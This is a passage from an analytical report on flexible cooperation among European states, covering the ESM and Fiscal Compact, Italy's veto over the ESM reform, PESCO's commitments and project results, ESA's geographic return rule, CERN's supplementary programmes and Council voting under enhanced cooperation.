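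Bulgaria's entry reduced France's share from 20.06% to 19.91%, so France can no longer block an 80% decision alone when every member votes. Because the majority is a share of the votes cast, France could still block one if members with a combined share of more than about 0.46% did not vote. The 80% rule can also cause delays. In 2022 finance ministers could not agree on a new managing director for months, and an acting one had to take over in October.

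The emergency procedure mainly reduces the power of small states. In July 2015 Finland, with less than 2% of the votes, was among the members most reluctant to lend to Greece again. It eventually agreed, and the ESM did not need the procedure. The possibility of an emergency vote may still have weakened Finland's threat to refuse.

### What the Court of Justice allowed

A treaty among some members cannot override EU law. De Witte cites a 2006 judgment in which the Court found that Spain had violated the free movement rights of EU citizens' relatives when it applied a rule from the Schengen convention. The Fiscal Compact therefore applies only as far as it is compatible with EU law.

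Thomas Pringle, an independent member of the Irish parliament, challenged the ESM in case C-370/12. He argued that it broke the EU treaties' ban on states taking on one another's debts. He also argued that governments could not ratify the ESM Treaty before an amendment to Article 136 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union took effect. The amendment, which all 27 governments approved in March 2011, stated that euro states could create a rescue fund if its loans came with strict conditions.

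In November 2012 the Court ruled against Pringle on every point. It held that an ESM loan does not take over a state's debts, because the state remains responsible to its creditors and must also repay the ESM. Strict conditions also give the state a reason to manage its budget soundly. The Court added that the amendment only confirmed a power the states already had, so they had not needed to wait for it.

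The amendment to Article 136 took effect on 1 May 2013, seven months after the ESM Treaty, according to Irish Treaty Series' *European Council Decision amending Article 136* (2014). Waiting for it would have delayed the ESM considerably. The Czech president, Václav Klaus, had refused to sign the amendment, and his successor signed it in April 2013. The Czech Republic could therefore have held up the ESM, even though it was outside the euro and contributed nothing to the fund.

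The ESM relies on EU institutions for much of its work. The Commission, with the ECB, negotiates loan conditions and monitors whether borrowers meet them, and the Court settles disputes between members. All 27 governments authorised the use of the Commission and the ECB in June 2011. In Pringle, the Court accepted this arrangement because it gave the two institutions no power to make decisions of their own and did not change the essential character of their role under EU law. In a 2016 case about the rescue of Cyprus's banks, the Court added that the Commission must respect EU fundamental rights even when it acts for the ESM.

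Using EU institutions for the Fiscal Compact was more controversial, because Britain had not agreed to that treaty. Cameron initially objected but did not go to court. The drafters relied on a provision of EU law that lets the Court settle disputes between member states, so the Commission cannot sue under the Compact. It can only report that a state has failed to adopt the budget rule, and another government must then bring the case.

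### Why the treaties stayed outside EU law

The parties to the Fiscal Compact promised to take steps within five years, by 1 January 2018, to bring its substance into EU law. The ESM Treaty contains no such promise. In December 2017 the Commission proposed a directive containing part of the Compact and a regulation to turn the ESM into an EU body called the European Monetary Fund, but governments adopted neither.

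Both proposals needed unanimity in the Council, and governments had little reason to agree. EU legislation already covered much of the Compact, and opponents of austerity did not want to entrench its budget rule further. The ESM's main lenders also wanted to keep national control over their money. In Germany, for example, parliament must approve new rescue loans.

Schengen's founders set no deadline for bringing its rules into EU law, but governments did so 14 years after the first agreement, as part of a general treaty revision. They have undertaken no comparable revision since Lisbon. InDivEU's *When and how to use differentiated integration?* ranks amending the EU treaties as the least feasible way to create new cooperation, well behind treaties among some members. Bringing Schengen into EU law also involved little money, whereas doing the same with the ESM would have changed who controlled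 up to €500 billion in loans.

In 2023 the Commission argued that its proposals for new EU budget rules would bring the Compact's substance into EU law. The EU adopted a revised version in 2024, but the Compact remains in force. It still refers to medium-term targets and a standard pace of debt reduction that the new rules dropped. This mismatch probably has little practical effect because EU law takes precedence.

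### Italy's veto over the ESM reform

In early 2021 the ESM's members signed a reform that would let the ESM lend up to €68 billion to the Single Resolution Fund if the fund ran out. The fund holds about €80 billion, collected from banks, to help wind up failing banks. The finance minister chairing the ESM's board expected the reform to take effect in January 2022, according to Agence Europe (2021).

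The reform is still not in force because every signatory must ratify it, as the ESM notes. Twenty of the 21 members have ratified or joined it, including Bulgaria in June 2026. For Italy, Verdragenbank's *Agreement amending the Treaty establishing the European Stability Mechanism* lists only a signature from January 2021. Italy's lower house rejected ratification in December 2023 by 184 votes to 72. The two largest parties in Giorgia Meloni's coalition, long-time critics of the ESM, voted against it.

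On 9 November 2026 the ESM's managing director, Pierre Gramegna, again called for ratification, but Italy showed no sign of ratifying, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Mes*. In June Kyriakos Pierrakakis, who chairs the meetings of euro finance ministers, had called the impasse a missed opportunity but stressed that the ESM could still do its job under the existing treaty, Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor reported. The ESM can still lend to governments, and the missing support would matter mainly if a banking crisis exhausted the resolution fund, which has not happened.

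Requiring every signatory to ratify the ESM reform gave small states a veto that they did not have over the founding treaty, which had a threshold of 90% of the capital. Malta, with 0.09% of the capital, could have stopped the reform but not the founding treaty. Italy could have blocked both. The reform would have failed without Italy even under the original threshold, because the other members hold only 82.5% of the capital. A threshold based on the number of states, like the one in the Fiscal Compact, would have let them go ahead.

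But such a threshold would be harder to justify for the ESM. Each party to the Compact made a commitment about its own budget, whereas the reform would put Italy's money to a new use. Italy has paid in €14.3 billion and could be required to pay up to €125 billion in total.

The other 20 members could instead sign another treaty and support the resolution fund themselves. To replace Italy's share, each would have to commit about 21% more, and Italian banks would still benefit because they belong to the same resolution system. The founders might have avoided this problem by allowing a large majority to add new tasks while protecting the capital of members that disagreed. The Ukraine loan protects non-participants in a similar way, but investors might have charged the ESM higher interest if only some members had guaranteed part of its lending.

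## PESCO and the choice between broad and demanding membership

Permanent Structured Cooperation (PESCO) lets willing states work together on defence within EU law, whereas the Fiscal Compact and the ESM took them outside it. The drafters of the Lisbon Treaty intended PESCO for states with strong armed forces, but 25 of the EU's then 28 members joined at its launch in December 2017, and only Malta is outside today. So many states could join because membership imposed very few commitments that others could enforce.

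### What the treaty provided for

Article 42(6) of the Treaty on European Union reserves PESCO for states that meet "higher criteria" of military capability and have accepted stricter obligations towards each other. Enhanced cooperation needs at least nine states, but PESCO has no minimum, so a few states could have started it if a qualified majority in the Council had approved.

Under Article 46, a state that wants to take part notifies the Council and the High Representative, who runs the EU's foreign policy. Participants decide by qualified majority whether to admit a latecomer or suspend a member that no longer meets the criteria. A state can leave by giving notice. Nearly all other decisions need unanimity among the participants.

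Protocol 10 requires participants to develop their forces, join multinational units and equipment programmes, and work with the European Defence Agency, which promotes joint arms projects. The most measurable requirement is to be able to send a combat unit on a mission within 5 to 30 days and keep it there for at least 30 days. But most members had been contributing to such units, the EU's battlegroups, since 2005. *PESCO at the Crossroads* (Hofer and Leuprecht, 2026) therefore regards this requirement as already met in practice. The treaty's "higher criteria" would have excluded few states even if governments had applied them strictly.

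### France's small group and Germany's large one

Governments left PESCO unused for eight years after the Lisbon Treaty took effect. In 2010 Belgium, Hungary and Poland proposed an inclusive version that would avoid a two-speed Europe in defence, but France and Britain were losing interest. Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014, Britain's vote to leave the EU in 2016 and Donald Trump's doubts about NATO revived interest in PESCO.

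France wanted a small group of militarily capable states that would accept strict targets. Its forces were overstretched in Africa, and it wanted partners that could fight alongside them and help Europe act without the United States. Germany wanted as many members as possible. It saw PESCO mainly as a way to build military equipment together and to show unity after Britain's vote to leave, and it feared that an exclusive group would divide the EU again.

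The two governments reached a compromise in July 2017, with support from Italy and Spain. States could join without meeting the criteria if they promised to work towards them in phases, and each could set its own timetable. This turned a plan for variable geometry into something closer to multi-speed integration, but with no deadline for the slower states to catch up.

The compromise attracted almost every EU member state. Twenty-three signed up in November 2017, and Ireland and Portugal followed in December. Poland joined despite its worry that PESCO might weaken NATO.

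France was disappointed, and within months it started the European Intervention Initiative, a smaller group outside the EU. According to Hofer and Leuprecht, the group has stayed largely informal and has struggled to produce tangible results. The initiative only partly tests the French position, because it selected its members but did not bind them to strict targets or give them new money.

### Twenty commitments for everyone

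All participants accept the same 20 commitments. Among other things, they promise to increase their defence budgets regularly, make more forces available for missions, and take part in at least one joint project. They also promise to raise investment, mainly in new equipment and research, to 20% of defence spending. That benchmark applies to the participants collectively, so no single government can breach it.

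Each participant writes an annual national implementation plan explaining how it is meeting the commitments, and the other participants can read it. Every second year, a political letter from a national authority must accompany the plan. PESCO's secretariat, which the European Defence Agency runs with the EU's diplomatic service and military staff, assesses the plans. The High Representative then reports to the Council, which can issue recommendations.

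The Council of the EU's *Permanent Structured Cooperation (PESCO)* emphasises that the commitments are legally binding. The Council can suspend a state that does not fulfil them, but it has never done so. Many commitments are too vague for a breach to be clear, and governments that fall short on some commitments have little reason to punish others for doing the same. Suspension would also be a mild penalty for a reluctant state, and its partners would lose a contributor. The Council has been just as reluctant to fine euro members for excessive deficits.

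In Gilligan's model, each state also has its own obligation, but the states bargain over each one and punish cheating. PESCO has neither the bargaining nor the punishment. Each government largely decides how fast it will move and then reports on its own progress.

### Projects that each state chooses

Participants also form smaller groups for particular projects, such as a patrol ship, a cyber defence team or a training centre. Each project has at least one coordinating state. The project's members must all agree on its aims, what each contributes and whether to admit any newcomer. Other participants can ask to be observers, who usually attend meetings but have no say in decisions.

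Hofer and Leuprecht find that the average state takes an active part in about 17 projects and observes another 11. France, Germany and Italy coordinate roughly 60% of the projects. Poland has been much less active, although it spends a larger share of its GDP on defence than any other EU member. It wanted weapons quickly and bought them from South Korea and the United States. Because Poland is one of the most committed states, the project system has not brought such states together in the way France had hoped.

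### What the projects have delivered

By May 2025 participants had launched 83 projects and closed eight of them, according to the European Defence Agency (2025). One more has closed since. *X-Ray (or Post-Mortem?) of Permanent Structured Cooperation and Insights for European Cooperation* (Cordet, 2026) examines what all 83 had produced by the end of 2025. Cordet, who had previously worked on PESCO at the French defence ministry, counted a result as intermediate if it had practical use, such as an agreed list of military requirements, and ignored drafts.

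| Year of launch | Projects | Goal achieved | Intermediate result | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 17 | 2 | 10 | 5 |
| 2018 | 17 | 1 | 10 | 6 |
| 2019 | 13 | 0 | 12 | 1 |
| 2021 | 14 | 0 | 9 | 5 |
| 2023 | 11 | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| 2025 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Total | 83 | 3 | 45 | 35 |

Excluding projects launched in 2025, which could not fairly be expected to have results yet, a third of the projects had produced nothing and 4% had achieved their goal. Six of the nine closed projects ended without any result. Cordet regards those closures as honest because the states involved had accepted that they could not cooperate. Another 18 projects from 2023 or earlier were still open without a result.

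The three successes were a joint medical command led by Germany, an Estonian-led project on unmanned ground vehicles, and Military Mobility, a Dutch-led effort to move troops and equipment across borders faster. Calling Military Mobility a success is generous, since the European Defence Agency's *More PESCO projects enter delivery phase, report shows* (2026) describes continuing work on obstacles that slow military transport.

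In other cases, Cordet seems strict about what he counts as a success. He lists the Lithuanian-led cyber response teams as an intermediate result, although Ukraine asked for their help in February 2022. The agency also reports that a network of logistics hubs is now operational and that a cyber coordination centre is becoming a permanent EU body. On that evidence, the number of successes may have risen to four or five.

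It is harder to tell how many of the results are due to PESCO. Several projects have relied on OCCAR, a separate organisation that manages joint arms programmes for European governments. The European Defence Agency presents this as a normal division of labour, in which states agree on requirements in PESCO and buy the equipment elsewhere. Cordet takes it as a sign that PESCO adds little, citing a project on secure military radios that produced a common standard through OCCAR. That programme and the Eurodrone, a large surveillance drone, both began before PESCO existed, which supports his view in those two cases.

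### Are small groups more effective?

Cordet found no support for the common belief that small groups cooperate better. Projects with better results had more members on average, even among projects of similar age. Of the 34 launched in 2017 and 2018, those with no result averaged 4.6 active members, those with an intermediate result 6.4 and the three successes 18, according to his tables.

These averages do not show that adding members helps. States may join projects that are already going well, and a forum for sharing information can include many more states than a project to build a missile. Military Mobility alone has 30 members, including five from outside the EU. Cordet puts more weight on whether states are really interested and whether the coordinator makes an attractive proposal.

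The figures also do not refute the French position of 2017. France wanted a group that was small because its members had accepted strict obligations, whereas a PESCO project can be small because few states were interested. Germany has itself moved towards smaller groups, launching six projects in 2025, five of them with only one partner.

### Progress on the commitments

The official assessments are most positive about spending. According to PESCO's own review of 2017 to 2025, the overwhelming majority of participants regularly increased their defence budgets, and together they reached the 20% benchmark for investment. The review calls for more effort to develop military capabilities jointly.

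Governments had strong reasons to spend more whether or not PESCO existed. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and in June 2025 NATO members, who include most EU states, promised to spend 5% of GDP on defence and security by 2035. The increase in spending is therefore poor evidence that PESCO has deepened cooperation. PESCO has done worse on joint development, which is a better measure because governments under threat can easily buy weapons alone, as Poland did.

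In a 2024 report published by the Council of the EU, the High Representative noted progress on several commitments but concluded that "further effort is needed for PESCO to achieve the purpose embedded in its name". A year later the European Defence Agency blamed many of the remaining shortfalls on uneven commitment by member states.

Participants began a strategic review of PESCO in November 2023. A year later they concluded that its principles were still valid but that the 20 commitments needed updating and streamlining. Agence Europe's *EU Council calls for update of Permanent Structured Cooperation* reports that they asked the High Representative to propose legal changes by May 2025. A new phase has since begun and is planned to last until 2030, but PESCO's own account of it doesn't mention a revised list of commitments. The 2024 conclusions left the procedure for suspending a state unchanged,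 so shorter and clearer commitments would help mainly by making it easier to see which states were falling behind.

### Denmark, Malta and states outside the EU

Denmark could join PESCO after its voters ended the defence exemption in 2022. The Danish parliament approved membership in March 2023, and the Council confirmed it that May. Malta has stayed out because PESCO might conflict with the neutrality clause in its constitution, and it wanted to see how the arrangement developed. Austria and Ireland, which are also neutral, joined at the start. Ireland's government argued that it could choose the parts it found useful, such as cyber security, and would not be buying fighter jets or aircraft carriers.

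States outside the EU cannot join PESCO itself, but since November 2020 they have been able to ask to join individual projects. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had pushed for this in 2018, partly to keep Britain involved in European defence. France, Germany, Italy and Spain were more cautious about depending on foreign arms firms, while Austria, Cyprus and Greece objected to possible Turkish participation.

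The resulting conditions are strict. The applicant must share the EU's values, bring substantial expertise or money to the project, and have an agreement with the EU on protecting secret information. The EU must not become dependent on the applicant through its participation, and the applicant must not be able to restrict how members use or export what they develop. Both the project's members and the participating states in the Council must approve the request unanimously. A separate arrangement then sets out the newcomer's rights, including any say in decisions.

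| Country | Projects it has joined or been invited to join |
|---|---|
| United States | Military Mobility |
| Norway | Military Mobility |
| Britain | Military Mobility |
| Canada | Military Mobility, logistics hubs |
| Switzerland | Military Mobility, cyber training ranges |

None of these projects develops a weapon. The condition on exports is probably one reason, since the United States in particular often controls the resale of equipment containing American technology. Turkey applied to join Military Mobility in 2021 but did not get in. The strategic review had called for closer cooperation with Ukraine, but in February 2026 Ukraine was neither a member nor an observer of any project, according to Hofer and Leuprecht.

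The American position changed once there was a specific project to join. In 2019 the US Department of Defense warned that PESCO could duplicate NATO's work and waste scarce resources. Two years later the United States joined PESCO's Military Mobility project, which helps move American troops across Europe.

### The projects of common interest

In 2025 the EU created a different kind of defence project, the European Defence Project of Common Interest, under the European Defence Industry Programme. A group of at least four member states can propose one, and it becomes eligible for EU funding if the Council approves it. The Commission received nine proposals in 2026 and recommended five, which the Council approved on 28 September, as Eunews' *Defence* (2026) reports. The five projects cover drones and defences against them, maritime and seabed defence, space, air and missile defence, and protection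 of the EU's eastern border.

Euronews' *European Commission attempts to spur EU defence teamwork* (2026) reports that the Commission hopes the projects will discourage states from buying equipment separately. Norway and Ukraine are partners, according to The Brussels Times' *EU member states unite on drones, missile defence, and seabed security*, so Ukraine has gained a role in these projects that it did not have in PESCO.

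Membership is again broad, with 17 to 28 countries in each project. EUISS's *Joining forces* (2026), a commentary from the EU's own security think tank, warns that these projects risk repeating PESCO's weakness of wide participation without agreement on priorities. Its concern about numbers seems at odds with Cordet's findings, but most PESCO projects have not yet reached the point of buying equipment, when governments must settle designs, delivery dates and each country's share of the work. Each additional participant can make agreement harder.

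The EUISS also notes that the projects overlap with existing ones. For example, Germany leads a separate group that buys air defence systems, and Poland is already fortifying its eastern border. Governments may hesitate to put such work under an EU project if that means giving up some control.

The EU has set aside €325 million for these projects. mitk.am's *Դեսպանները հավանություն են տվել պաշտպանության ոլորտի հինգ խոշոր համատեղ նախագծի* (2026) reports that each of the five will receive €60 million and that the other €25 million is for proposals that need more work. A second round of proposals is due by the end of April 2027. The rejected proposals, which included a shared data space for military AI, can compete again.

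These are small sums for major weapons programmes. Großwald's *EU Names First Five Defence Projects of Common Interest Under EDIP* (2026) puts the projects' planned cost at up to €80 billion each. €60 million would cover less than 0.1% of a project that size. It could pay for planning and early design but not for a missile defence system.

### Can a budget do what commitments could not?

A government can interpret its PESCO commitment to closer cooperation in its own favour. A project budget can avoid this problem because everyone can see whether a government has paid the agreed sum. If it has not, the others can withhold the equipment or the contracts, which is easier than suspending it from PESCO.

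For this to work, the participants have to provide most of the money themselves, under terms that make it costly to withdraw. The projects of common interest do not yet meet that condition. EU approval makes them eligible for grants, but most of the planned spending depends on later decisions by national governments. A proposed European Competitiveness Fund may provide more EU money, depending on the disputed budget for 2028 to 2034.

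EU funding can also lead states to create projects mainly to collect it. The European Defence Fund, which pays for research and development by groups of companies, adds a 10% bonus when their work is linked to a PESCO project. Thirty projects are now linked this way. Cordet suspects that states created some of them artificially to obtain the bonus, and he found that some PESCO projects were empty. Paying in stages, after participants have contributed their own share and agreed on a design, would make it harder to create projects just for the money.

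## The European Space Agency's optional programmes and geographic return

Governments have yet to commit most of the money that the EU's new defence projects would need, whereas the European Space Agency (ESA) has raised money for joint technology since 1975. ESA's members choose which optional programmes to fund and how much to pay. ESA then gives each member's firms contracts roughly in proportion to what that member pays, a rule known as geographic return. Critics argue that this rule makes European rockets and satellites slower and more expensive to build.

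### ELDO's failure and the 1973 bargain

ESA replaced two organisations, one for scientific satellites and one for rockets. The second, the European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO), never put a satellite into orbit. Britain built the first stage of ELDO's Europa rocket, France the second and West Germany the third, and each government handled its own contracts. ELDO's staff had little authority over the firms, so nobody was fully responsible for making the stages work together. By 1966 the expected cost had roughly doubled. Britain, the largest contributor, negotiated a smaller share and later refused to pay for new versions. The last Europa launch failed in November 1971.

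France still wanted a European rocket. The United States had refused to launch Symphonie, a Franco-German communications satellite, unless Europe agreed not to use it commercially, as Marco Aliberti of the European Space Policy Institute recalls in *ESA chief calls for greater European space autonomy*. West Germany was more interested in crewed spaceflight with the Americans, and Britain in communications satellites.

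On 31 July 1973, European ministers agreed to three space projects, each led by a country that would pay more than half its cost. France would lead the Ariane rocket and pay more than 60%. West Germany would lead Spacelab, a laboratory to fly inside the American space shuttle, and Britain would lead Marots, a satellite for communication with ships. All three governments also took smaller shares in the others' projects. Their experience with the European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO) had convinced them to put one body in charge of a rocket, so the French space agency managed Ariane, which first flew in December 1979.

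The bargain let each government get the project it wanted without persuading the other two to want it as much, but it did not ensure that the projects were equally useful. Ariane led the commercial launch market in the 1990s, whereas NASA received the first Spacelab in exchange for flights and bought only one more.

### What every member must fund

ESA's *Convention for the establishment of a European Space Agency* (2005) divides the agency's work into mandatory and optional activities. All members must fund education, studies of future projects, basic technology research and the science programme, which builds space telescopes and planetary probes. Each pays in proportion to its average national income over the latest three years for which statistics are available, up to 25% of the total. The Council, where every member is represented, can temporarily reduce a member's contribution, for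 example because its income per head is low.

A majority of members can approve the content of the science programme, but they must set its budget for each five-year period unanimously. One reluctant government can therefore hold down spending for everyone, as in the single-rule examples of the trade-off between breadth and depth. This probably helps explain why the mandatory part of the budget is small. According to Mathieu (2019), science took 9.2% and basic activities 4.2% of an annual ESA budget of €5.6 billion, while Earth observation alone took 26%.

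A member is in an optional programme unless it formally declares that it is not interested. Under the Convention, participants pay according to national income by default, but they can unanimously agree on different shares. In practice each state offers the amount it wants to pay, so the shares can bear little relation to a country's size. In 2025, for example, Luxembourg subscribed €11.4 million to a programme for computer models of the Earth, while Germany subscribed €2.8 million.

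### The life of an optional programme

The chair of the Council sends each proposal for an optional programme to all members. A majority of all members, counting those that do not intend to pay, must accept it as an ESA activity. Members then have three months to opt out. The participants write a declaration setting out the programme's phases, timetable, expected cost, contribution shares and first binding commitment. A state that cannot accept these terms drops out, and others can join later on conditions agreed with the participants.

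Governments do much of their bargaining over money at ministerial councils, usually held every three years. They announce their subscriptions in several rounds, so they can change their offers after seeing the others'. According to ESA's *Subscription to optional programmes at the CM25* (2025), the official record of the November 2025 meeting in Bremen, the budget rises automatically if offers exceed the planned amount by no more than 20%. If the excess is larger, the participants must deal with the extra money separately. Norway made its entire subscription subject to later confirmation, and Belgium did the same with part of its own.

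Participants in an optional programme may withdraw because of rising costs only if the overrun exceeds 20% of the original estimate, excluding increases caused by general inflation. For a programme expected to cost €500 million, the total would have to exceed €600 million. If some states leave, those that want to continue must work out how to do so without the leavers' money. Each departure raises the bill for the remaining states, which are also free to leave, so one withdrawal could lead to others.

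A state that leaves an optional programme keeps the rights it has acquired, but must still pay its share of the spending already approved for the current phase. The participants can also unanimously agree in the declaration that a departing state must pay its full share of the original budget. This protects the others from a sudden loss of money, though it may discourage a cautious state from subscribing.

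### Who votes on a programme

Each member has one vote in the Council, however much it pays. A member cannot vote on matters that concern only a programme it does not take part in. The same applies in ESA's committees, unless all the participants decide to let outsiders vote. A member also loses its vote on a programme if it owes that programme more than a year's contribution.

Two-thirds of the participants must approve a programme's annual budget. To start a new phase or end the programme early, those two-thirds must also provide at least two-thirds of the money. In exploration, which includes missions to the Moon and Mars, Germany provided 29.7% of the 2025 subscriptions. On these figures, it could not block a new phase alone, but it could with Belgium, because together they provided 33.4%, just over the one-third needed. Romania, the only one of ESA's 23 members that did not subscribe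 to exploration, had a vote on whether ESA should accept the programme but has none on how the participants run it.

Countries outside ESA can also take part in its programmes, and the Convention allows the participants to give them a vote on matters concerning only those programmes. Canada subscribed €91.5 million to FutureEO, ESA's Earth observation research programme, slightly more than Britain did. According to the Canadian Space Agency, the rule on fair industrial return applies to Canada as it does to members. Canada therefore has a stronger position in ESA than Norway has in Schengen, where Norway has no vote.

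### How ESA measures geographic return

ESA measures geographic return with a coefficient:

return coefficient = a state's share of contracts ÷ its share of contributions

Suppose a state pays for 10% of a programme and its firms win €34 million of the €400 million in contracts that ESA places. Their share is 8.5%, so the coefficient is 8.5 ÷ 10, or 0.85. The firms would have needed another €6 million in contracts to reach the Convention's ideal of 1.

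The coefficient compares shares, so it does not show how much of a government's money goes back to its firms. If the programme cost €500 million and ESA spent €100 million of that on its own staff and facilities, the state paid €50 million and its firms received €34 million.

ESA also weights contracts by their technological interest, because building an instrument does more for a country's industry than pouring concrete. If €10 million of the state's contracts were for simple work counted at half value, and everything else counted in full, its firms would have €29 million of a weighted total of €395 million, and the coefficient would fall to 0.73.

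The Convention guarantees an overall coefficient of at least 0.8 across all ESA contracts. Every five years the Council reviews the results and can set a higher minimum for the next period. ESA's *Industrial policy and geographical distribution* gives 0.98 as an example of such a minimum. According to European Spaceflight's *ESA Director General Reaffirms Geo-Return Policy as “Fundamental”*, all members achieve between 0.9 and 0.95 over five years, but under the Convention's formula they cannot all be below 1, because the shares of contracts and of contributions each add up to 100%. The range makes more sense as the least that a member can expect. Britain, for instance, had a coefficient of 0.99 at the end of 2024, according to the UK Space Agency.

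ESA calculates the coefficients every quarter. If a member's coefficient seems likely to fall below the minimum, the Director General must propose a remedy. This takes precedence over the normal rules for awarding contracts, so ESA can favour that country's firms even when another bidder would ordinarily win. In the example, raising the state's coefficient to 1 over the next €100 million of contracts would mean giving its firms €16 million, well above its 10% share.

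ESA calculates returns for each programme as well as overall, and sets minimum returns for each category of programme. These rules limit its freedom to offset a shortfall in satellites with extra work on rockets. A company preparing a bid therefore has to look for partners in the right countries as well as partners with the right skills.

### What members chose in 2025

Members subscribed a final total of €22.3 billion at the Bremen meeting, the most in ESA's history. ESA (2025) calculates that this was 31% more than in 2022, or 17% more after inflation. In 2022, members had subscribed €16.9 billion of the €18.5 billion that ESA wanted, according to The Space Review. The Bremen total slightly exceeded ESA's proposed €22.25 billion, a figure reported in SpacePolicyOnline's *ESA Member States Pledge Record Level of Funding* (2025).

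Members did not allocate that money as ESA had planned. The table compares the amounts ESA sought with the amounts members subscribed for six programmes or parts of programmes.

| Programme | Sought (€ million) | Subscribed (€ million) | Share covered | Largest subscriber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 3,773 | 2,976 | 79% | Germany, 30% |
| FutureEO, Earth observation research | 1,904 | 1,800 | 95% | Germany, 31% |
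| NAVISP, navigation technology | 209 | 205 | 98% | Britain, 26% |
| InCubed, commercial Earth observation | 60 | 93 | 154% | France, 19% |
| Satellite observation for security, first phase | 100 | 167 | 167% | Poland, 33% |
| ESCA+, a Spanish part of the security programme | 325 | 325 | 100% | Spain, 100% |

Exploration received almost €800 million less than ESA had requested, while two much smaller programmes received over 50% more than requested. European Spaceflight's *Exploration and the UK Emerge as the Biggest Losers of CM25* identifies exploration and Britain's contribution as the largest reductions. Technology accounted for 22% of the total, according to ESA, and €3.6 billion was for projects that also rely on private funding. Ministers agreed to raise science spending, which is part of the mandatory budget, by 3.5% a year above inflation.

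The optional system also helped ESA enter the sensitive field of security. ESA's Convention limits it to peaceful purposes, which ministers now interpret as allowing non-aggressive defence uses. Neutral Austria and Ireland each put €1 million into the first phase of the security programme, while Poland subscribed €55 million. Sweden and Britain subscribed nothing to that phase, but the others could proceed without them.

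### Does geographic return cost more than it brings in?

In his 2024 report on the EU's competitiveness, Mario Draghi argued that geographic return makes European industry duplicate capacity and slows its response to a changing launch market. A main contractor may have to use a supplier from a particular country even if a better one is available elsewhere. Advanced Television's *ESA contemplates major rule change* (2024) notes that people in the industry often blame such restrictions for delays. France, whose large space industry would probably gain from open competition, is also a regular critic, according to de Selding's *ESA: GEO return is fundamental to us*.

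These arguments are plausible, but they do not measure the extra cost. Ariane 6 first flew in July 2024, about four years late, and its critics often mention the spread of work across Europe. The pandemic and technical problems also delayed it, so geographic return cannot account for the whole delay. CEPS's *Building a European competitive edge in space* (2026) finds that Europe's capable but dispersed space industry struggles to grow. Geographic return probably contributes to this, although Europe's governments would have supported national firms without it.

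ESA defends the rule by arguing that governments subscribe more when they know their own firms will get the work. The subscriptions fit this argument. Belgium and Switzerland together provide 74% of the money for PRODEX, through which countries pay for scientific instruments that their own institutes and firms help to build. Spain funds all of ESCA+ through ESA, and would have little reason to do so if most of the contracts went abroad. Governments also pay ESA to manage national projects, such as Greece's satellite programme, which received another €361 million in June 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe opens astronaut mission talks as space priorities shift* (2026). But none of this shows how much governments would have paid without the rule.

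A simple calculation shows how large the effect on subscriptions would have to be. If geographic return raises costs by a fraction *p*, and members would subscribe a fraction *q* less without it, ESA can do more with the rule when

*q* > *p* / (1 + *p*)

If the geographic return rule adds 10% to costs, ESA can still buy more with the rule than without it if abolishing it would cut subscriptions by more than 9.1%, or about €2 billion of the 2025 total. If the rule adds 25%, the cut would have to exceed 20%, or about €4.5 billion. Germany alone subscribed about €5.1 billion, according to DLR's *Germany invests 5.4 billion euros in the future of European space* (2025).

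Members might plausibly withdraw €2 billion, but a withdrawal of €4.5 billion is less likely because the largest contributors also have the strongest firms. The rule is therefore probably worth keeping if its cost is modest. The calculation omits the harm from delay, which matters most for rockets because late ones lose customers to competitors. It also treats all members alike. Eurospace's *Towards an evolution of the ESA Geographical Return*, a position paper from the industry's trade association, stresses the need to protect the investments of "emerging" space countries, whose firms might win little in open competition.

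### Reforms since 2024

ESA has tried to loosen its geographic return rule without giving it up. In December 2024, a group of officials and industry representatives proposed fewer separate accounts in which each country's return must balance, and broader programmes in which ESA could move work around more easily, European Spaceflight reports. These changes would make it easier to match suppliers to countries than it is within each small programme, while still guaranteeing each country's overall return.

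The European Launcher Challenge, which supports new private rocket companies, goes further by applying a principle called "fair contribution". Companies first choose the suppliers they need, and governments then adjust their contributions to match where the work has gone. A company can pick the best engine maker in Europe without checking how much the engine maker's country has subscribed. The risk is that the country may refuse to pay its share afterwards, or may wait to see whether its firms win work before offering anything.

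Members were due to vote on a revised policy for the whole agency at the Bremen meeting. ESA's announcement of the results mentioned two resolutions, one on Europe's future in space and one on mandatory funding, but no new rule on geographic return. In October 2026 the Council discussed exploration, relations with the EU and an extra ministerial meeting in Rome on 15 December, according to ESA (2026). That meeting is meant to set a direction for exploration, and the main funding decisions are to follow in 2028. For now the launcher programme remains the clearest departure from the old rule, and its results should help show whether governments will still pay when their firms have no guaranteed share.

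### CERN's supplementary programmes

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, also began with a basic programme for all members and supplementary programmes for those willing to pay more. It built the Intersecting Storage Rings, a collider that opened in 1971, as a supplementary programme. That year, ten of its twelve members agreed to fund a much larger accelerator, the Super Proton Synchrotron. CERN has since paid for its main accelerators mostly from the budget that all members share. Physicists from every member state can use the same large machine, so their governments have less reason than ESA's members to fund different projects.

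CERN also tracks how much work each member's firms receive, but it corrects imbalances more cheaply. When the lowest bid for a supply contract comes from a country that already has its fair share, a bidder from a country with too little work can win by matching that price, provided its original bid was within 20% of it. This method works well for magnets and cables, which CERN can specify exactly, but would be harder to apply to a new rocket, for which bidders may offer quite different designs.

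## Who votes when only some members take part

In ESA, a state that does not subscribe to a programme has no vote on how the participants run it. Deciding who votes is harder in the EU, because the same Council and Parliament make laws for all 27 states and laws for only some of them. Letting every government vote on everything would allow those outside a policy to block laws that they would never have to obey, but if only the participants voted, they might take decisions that affect everyone. The EU's voting rules for these cases differ between the Council, the Parliament and the agencies.

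### Speaking without a vote

Under Article 330 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, in Part Six, *Institutional and Financial Provisions*, all governments may take part in the Council's discussions on enhanced cooperation, but only the participants vote. If the subject requires unanimity, only their votes count towards it. Under Article 20 in the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union*, the resulting laws bind only the participants. The Amsterdam text, in the *Treaty on European Union (consolidated version)* (1997), already let all governments join the discussions but only participants vote. Governments later relaxed several other conditions for enhanced cooperation, as De Witte describes, but kept this rule.

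A qualified majority uses the Council's usual percentages, applied only to the participating states. If 24 states take part, a law needs the support of at least 14 (55% of 24 is 13.2), and its supporters must represent at least 65% of the 24 states' population. In a group of nine, the smallest the treaty allows, five states could be enough.

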